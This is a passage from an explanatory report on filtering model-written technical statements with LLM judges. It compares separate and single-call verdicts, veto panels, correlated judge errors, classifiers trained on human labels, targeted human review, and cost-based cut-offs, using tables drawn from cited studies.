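The second figure is less impressive than it looks. With five labelled writers, only one remains for testing, so the "largest" error is the error for that writer, averaged over the six possible choices. The writers were also quite similar, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4% valid. Guessing that the sixth writer matches the average of the other five gives an average error of 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error, but it needs 14 judges and thousands of human labels.

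The method assumes that each judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every writer. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that a judge's ability to spot an invalid comment may depend on the type of error or on who wrote the comment. Their low error suggests that the assumption was good enough for these writers, but it failed badly in Fiedler's biology test.

Yang and colleagues couldn't apply the method to their existing data because one judge and nine pairs of model and field give only nine pass rates for eleven unknowns. They would need more judges, and human labels for at least one model.

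### The errors that remain in the collection

All these methods correct the reported share but not the individual verdicts. In the first table, they can show that 86.8% of the original statements were valid without identifying which ones. The filtered collection of 860 still contains 18 invalid statements, and the discarded statements still include 26 valid ones.

This matters less for comparing models than for building a database, where a user may come across any of the 18 false passes. It also limits how much correction can improve the recall figure in the Llama study, because that figure depends on which statements are valid as well as how many. A person would have to check all 860 approved statements to find the 18 false passes, but only the 140 rejected statements to recover the 26 good ones.

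## Separate criteria, panels of judges and trained filters

Researchers need a better filter to reduce errors in the collection itself. They can ask for a verdict on each criterion, use several judges, train a classifier on human labels, or have people review selected statements. All four methods have drawbacks, often the loss of valid statements.

### One verdict per criterion

A judge can assess all the criteria in a single call or each criterion in a separate call. The usual argument for separate calls is the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects ratings of the others. For example, a statement with three exact figures looks expert, and a judge that has just rated it precise may be more likely to rate it true.

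*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested both arrangements on a different task. Judges saw an image, a question about it and two answers, and chose the better answer on each of several criteria. One question asked for a man's age as a single decade. The first answer gave a single decade but invented "period attire". The second gave a range across two decades, with no invented details. In separate calls, OpenAI's o4-mini preferred the first answer for completeness and the second for factual accuracy, as the human annotators did. In a single call, it preferred the first answer on both criteria and counted the second answer's vague age range as a factual flaw.

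The table shows how often four judges agreed with the annotators:

| Judge | Open-ended questions: separate calls | Open-ended questions: one call | Reasoning questions: separate calls | Reasoning questions: one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 64.9% | 69.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 68.8% | 80.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7% | 67.1% | 73.1% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 70.4% | 77.4% | 79.6% |

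A single call clearly hurt GPT-4o and slightly helped GPT-5. In seven of the eight comparisons, it also made the judge less likely to give different verdicts where the annotators' preferences conflicted. For GPT-4o on open-ended questions, the share of these cases with different verdicts fell from 66% to 39%. The halo effect therefore seems real, but it may matter less for newer models.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a similar result. Three inexpensive 2026 models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged 5,003 pairs of one text and one criterion. The paper compared them with Jev, a specialized judge that returns only probabilities. With separate calls, the language models were significantly more accurate than Jev in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 4. With the whole rubric in one call, the counts were 3 and 4. Using a single call cut the cost by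 45% for the OpenAI model, 44% for Google's and 18% for DeepSeek's. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could have hidden a small difference.

For a current model, starting with one call that returns a separate verdict for each criterion seems reasonable. If a test against human labels shows that the verdicts rise and fall together when they shouldn't, a separate call for each criterion may be worth the money.

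In both arrangements, small errors in the separate verdicts add up, as they did with the seven guidelines for research plans. If four independent checks each wrongly reject 3% of valid statements, together they reject about 11.5% of them (1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.115). In a batch with 900 valid statements and 100 invalid ones, the filter would wrongly reject about 103, so even if it caught every invalid statement, more than half of its rejections would be mistakes. If all four checks wrongly rejected the same statements, together they would reject only 3% of the valid ones. The figure for real judges is probably between 3% and 11.5%.

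A one-word verdict may hide just as large a loss. With a separate verdict for each criterion, a researcher can find the check that rejects too many statements, reword it, and rerun only that check. The researcher can also change the acceptance rule afterwards, for example to allow a doubtful verdict on wording but not on truth.

### A third answer, and the audit prompt rewritten

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software for judging with rubrics. The software makes a separate call for each criterion and requires a reason with each verdict. The judge can also answer "cannot assess", and the user chooses whether the software then leaves the criterion out of the score, gives it zero or partial credit, or treats it as failed.

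If the judge can't assess whether a statement is true and a validity filter skips that check, the statement can pass on grammar and informativeness alone. It is safer to hold such statements back and report them as a third group.

With these changes, the audit prompt of Yang and colleagues could look like this. The wording is only illustrative and would need testing against human labels. The judge receives the statement and the name of the field. For each question, it writes a one-sentence reason and then answers YES, NO or CANNOT TELL.

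1. **Sentence:** Is this a full sentence that asserts something?
2. **Context:** Could an expert in the field tell what to check from this sentence alone?
3. **Substance:** Would someone who has taken one course in the field probably learn something from it? Facts about who introduced a method count. Remarks about importance or progress don't.
4. **Wording:** Does it use technical terms in their usual sense?
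5. **Truth:** Is it correct in ordinary technical use? Answer CANNOT TELL if you don't know the specific claim.

The filter keeps a statement with five YES answers and discards any statement with a NO. It holds the rest to be checked against documents or by a person.

With the original prompt, a wrong learning rate, a platitude, a heading and an obscure fact about PyTorch could all get the same NO. With separate questions, the wrong learning rate would fail on truth, the platitude on substance and the heading on sentence form, while the obscure fact would be held for a check. However, the extra question about context would reject more valid statements. If each check wrongly rejects 3%, five checks lose about 14% of valid statements, compared with 11.5% for four. Plain code could handle part of the first question.

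The judge's reasons help people find patterns in the rejections, but they aren't proof of how it reached its verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that such explanations are rationalizations after the fact.

Models also differ in how they use a third answer. *ClaimDB* asked 30 models to check claims against large databases and to answer "not enough info" when the data couldn't settle a claim. GPT-5 mini, the most accurate model, failed to give that answer for about 22% of the claims that the data couldn't settle. A small Qwen3 model recognized 94% of those claims, but its figures imply that it also answered "not enough info" for more than half of the claims that the data could settle. These models could query the databases, so the rates for a judge working from memory may be quite different. Either habit would distort a filter, and testing a judge on a few dozen claims known to be unanswerable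 would show which habit it has.

### Panels and veto rules

The strictest way to combine verdicts from a panel of judges is to let any judge veto a statement. ClaimDB used this rule to clean its own collection. GPT-5 had written the claims, so the judges were models from Microsoft, xAI and Mistral, chosen to avoid a model favoring its own work. Each judge saw the correct answer from the database and decided whether the claim's label was right and whether the claim was self-contained. Judges answered two more questions about claims that the database couldn't settle. One objection on any question was enough to discard a claim, and the instructions included "If you are unsure, answer no".

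If a single objection is enough to discard a claim, every added judge or question raises the chance of losing a good one. Three judges answering two questions each give six verdicts, and with four questions each they give twelve. If each verdict on a good claim has an independent 1% chance of being a wrong objection, the panel discards about 6% of good claims with two questions and 11% with four.

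The panel flagged 5.6% of the claims for wrong labels, and the whole procedure removed about 14% of the collection. Annotators had labelled 300 claims, half for adjusting the prompt's wording and half for testing the final version, the only version with a reported result. The panel caught all four bad claims in the test half, but with so few, its true catch rate could be as low as 40%.

The same test suggests that most of the discarded claims were fine. The annotators found no wrong labels among the 150 claims, which makes a true rate above about 2.4% unlikely, yet the panel flagged 5.6%. They found four bad claims of any kind, so the true rate could be as high as 6.7%, but that is less than half of the 14% removed. The makers accepted this loss because they cared more about a clean benchmark than a large one.

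Jain and colleagues tried a milder veto in their study of programming feedback, where a simple majority vote among 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting any comment that at least four judges marked invalid raised this to 30.9%, while the panel still approved 95.5% of the valid comments. Among 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid, the veto would catch about 23 invalid comments instead of 14 and reject about 42 valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught more than half of the invalid comments but rejected far more valid ones than the panel did.

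The veto has a practical advantage over a majority vote because a missing verdict doesn't count as an objection. Before the researchers repaired badly formatted answers, the majority vote misjudged one model's quality by 14.8 points. Repairs reduced its largest error to 4.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the veto. But the researchers chose the veto's threshold of four by testing different thresholds against human labels, so the veto needs a calibration set too.

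### Why judges that err together add little

Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, because the others can outvote the one that is wrong. Jain and colleagues' judges often seem to have made the same mistakes. Most judges wrongly objected to fewer than 4% of valid comments. If all 14 had independently objected to 4% of them, four or more would have objected to the same valid comment about once in 550. The actual rate was about one in 22. Some of those comments may have been borderline or mislabeled by humans.

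Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), a different team from the one behind the audit, measured this dependence directly in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They sampled the same model several times and let the majority decide which of two answers was better. On deliberately tricky pairs, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

Their formula assumes that some items are easy for every judge and others are hard for every judge. The higher the correlation, the more extreme this division becomes, and the less an extra vote adds. Applied to three judges that are each right 80% of the time, it gives:

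| Correlation between errors | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 89.6% |
| 0.42 | 82.3% |
| 0.70 | 80.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 80.0% |

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies. At that correlation, three judges cost three times as much as one and gain about two points.

The formula fits real panels well, with a typical error below one point on both datasets, compared with eight or nine points for a prediction that assumed independence. The paper's own example is less convincing. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because a single vote was right less than half the time, adding independent votes would have lowered the panel's accuracy.

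Panels of models from different companies also fell short of the accuracy that independent errors would give. Rao and Callison-Burch combined three models from different families on a chatbot benchmark, and the panel matched 57.1% of the labels, while its best member alone matched 60.4%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, no panel was reliably more accurate than the best single judge.

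Yang, Hou and Yang also had pairs of judges debate. When a small Qwen3 model debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, the final verdicts were up to 32 points more accurate than the first-round ones. The program treated unreadable answers as votes for the first option, and nobody kept the logs needed to count these cases. The best debate between a Qwen3 model and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for GLM-5.1 alone, so it would have been simpler to use GLM-5.1 alone.

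A second judge may still be useful if it receives something the first lacks, such as documents. Disagreement between judges can also help choose statements for people to check.

### Filters trained on human labels

Researchers can train a classifier on human decisions instead of describing valid statements in a prompt. The classifier scores each new statement, and researchers choose the minimum score needed to pass.

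West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, did this with about 6.5 million everyday inferences written by GPT-3, such as that someone who starts running gets in shape. People labelled 10,000 of them as correct or incorrect. The researchers used 8,000 to train RoBERTa, a small language model, as a "critic" and kept the rest for tuning and testing. They then tried several cut-offs and had crowdworkers rate samples of what remained. The last two columns follow from the published sizes and acceptance rates:

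| Collection size | Accepted by people | Good inferences kept | Bad inferences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million (no filter) | 78.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 5.1 million | 88.4% | 88% | 58% |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 79% | 73% |
| 3.0 million | 95.3% | 56% | 90% |
| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 47% | 94% |

For comparison, people accepted 86.8% of a similar collection written by humans. The filtered collection's acceptance rate was well above that, but at the strictest setting the filter discarded more than half of the good inferences.

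Much of the critic's performance didn't depend on checking whether the two halves of an inference fit together. Random scoring gave 79.3, the full critic scored 94.0, and a version that couldn't relate the event to its consequence scored 87.1. This version could detect awkward or implausible phrases, but not that "X is wearing a shirt" is an odd result of "X cannot find his shirt". A small critic for technical statements would probably also learn to detect fluff and fragments sooner than wrong facts, since it has little knowledge to check facts against.

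A filter can also make a collection more uniform by favoring safe, conventional statements. West and colleagues tested for this by removing inferences that shared too much wording with another inference about the same event. This left 68% of the unfiltered collection and 80% of the most strictly filtered one, so the filter seemed to remove repetitive material. But the number of distinct inferences fell from 4.38 million to 2 million. The higher share is what matters for training data, but a measurement of how much a model knows would leave out the 2.38 million that were lost.

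Howard, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroComparatives*, applied the same idea to comparisons such as "Compared to helicopters, planes can often carry more cargo", and also trained their classifier on 10,000 labelled examples. People accepted 76.9% of the 8.7 million comparisons written by GPT-2, 84.4% of the half that the classifier scored highest, and 90.1% of the top fifth. By the same calculation as before, the top fifth contains only about 23% of the good comparisons.

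Their test for lost diversity measured how much the wording overlaps among comparisons for the same pair of objects, where 1 means complete overlap. The figure rose only from 0.64 to 0.65 after filtering. But the test can't detect whether the filter removed whole subjects, because it compares wording only within a pair. Losing whole subjects could be more serious for technical statements, since a classifier trained mostly on familiar topics may give low scores to obscure ones. Yang and colleagues could check for this by comparing the proportion of statements the filter keeps in each of their 25 subtopics.

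A newer kind of trained filter doesn't need labels for each task. Jev and Perplexity's Decider, the two "decision models" in the 2026 comparison, take any written criteria and return a probability for each permitted answer, so a researcher can move the cut-off without running them again. The Decider is an open model with 27 billion parameters, trained on about 626,000 examples. Jev judged all nine test sets for six cents, while Google's model, run with separate calls, cost 325 times as much.

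A model trained on labels for the exact task can still outperform a newer one. On a set of college chemistry answers, Jev matched the human grades 81.0% of the time and the three language models 76% to 79%. Rao and Callison-Burch raised another Gemini model from 78.0% to 80.7% by adding five graded examples to the prompt. They cite 86.8% agreement for an older RoBERTa classifier trained on about 6,700 grading decisions from the same exams. The studies may not have used identical test answers, but the gap is large for such a small model.

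Those labels are the main expense. At $7.50 each, 10,000 expert labels for technical statements would cost $75,000. The classifier also learns the labellers' mistakes, and it may do worse on statements from a model whose writing style it hasn't seen.

### Human review of selected statements

A filter can improve even when people label only some of the statements. Tsaneva and colleagues (2025) compared automatic checking with a hybrid of model and human checking on a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) about computer science. Using a language model alone raised precision, the share of retained facts that are correct, by 12%. But it lowered the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of correct facts retained), by 5%. The hybrid raised F1 by 5%.

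Precision can rise while F1 falls only if recall falls considerably. If precision and recall had both started at 80%, for example, a relative rise of 12% in precision and a relative fall of 5% in F1 would mean that recall dropped to about 66%. The model was removing correct facts along with wrong ones, and human review offset enough of this loss to make the combination better than no check.

The Llama audit shows why it matters which verdicts people review. The judge rejected 4,986 statements and approved 31,495. If the error rates from the 96 labelled statements applied to both groups, the cost of a full review at $7.50 a statement would be:

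| Group reviewed | Cost | Errors found | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rejected statements** | $37,000 | 935 valid statements to restore | $40 |
| **Approved statements** | $236,000 | 656 invalid statements to remove | $360 |

The second row depends on a single false pass among 48 statements, so its figures could be wrong by a large factor. Still, an hour spent reviewing rejections probably corrects many more errors than an hour reviewing approvals.

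Separate verdicts further narrow down which rejections people need to review. A rejected heading needs no review, but a statement that fails only on truth is worth checking again, because Hwang and colleagues found that only a third of such rejections were clearly right. Statements marked CANNOT TELL are also worth checking again.

Choosing which approved statements people should review is harder, because a judge's confidence is a weak guide to whether its verdict is right. On six of the seven test sets with graded scales, Jev was more confident in a right verdict than in a wrong one only 57% to 70% of the time, where 50% would be chance. On the seventh, its confidence was useless. A second model would probably miss most of the remaining errors too, since the language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors. People should therefore review a random sample of the statements that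 every judge approved with confidence, as well as those with a low probability of being valid.

### Choosing by the cost of each error

The right strictness depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a filter has a trustworthy probability that a statement is valid, it should keep the statement when that probability is above:

Cost of a false pass ÷ (cost of a false pass + cost of a false rejection)

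The cut-off is 50% when both errors are equally bad, 80% when a false pass is four times as bad as a false rejection, and 25% when a false rejection is three times as bad as a false pass. These cut-offs work only if the probabilities are fairly accurate. On two test sets with yes-or-no criteria, Jev's probabilities were off by about 6 and 10 percentage points on average.

Without reliable probabilities, a researcher can count both errors at several cut-offs and multiply them by their costs. For the inferences in West and colleagues' collection, the best of the five options would be:

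| Cost of a false pass relative to a false rejection | Best collection |
|---|---|
| One third | 6.5 million (no filter) |
| Equal | 5.1 million |
| Three times | 4.4 million |
| Twenty times | 2.5 million |

A reference database that people will trust belongs near the bottom of the table. A strict veto or a high cut-off suits it, as does requiring documents to support each entry. A lenient filter makes more sense when people will review the results anyway, because they can reject a wrongly passed statement in a minute or so but will never see a valid one that the filter removed.

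Counting what a model knows is different, because keeping bad statements and rejecting good ones offset each other in the total. The best cut-off for a count makes these two errors equally common. The lightest filter on West and colleagues' collection happens to come very close. It keeps about 590,000 bad inferences and removes about 590,000 good ones, so the 5.1 million that remain match the number that were good at the start. The same cut-off would overcount what a weaker model knows and undercount what a stronger one knows.
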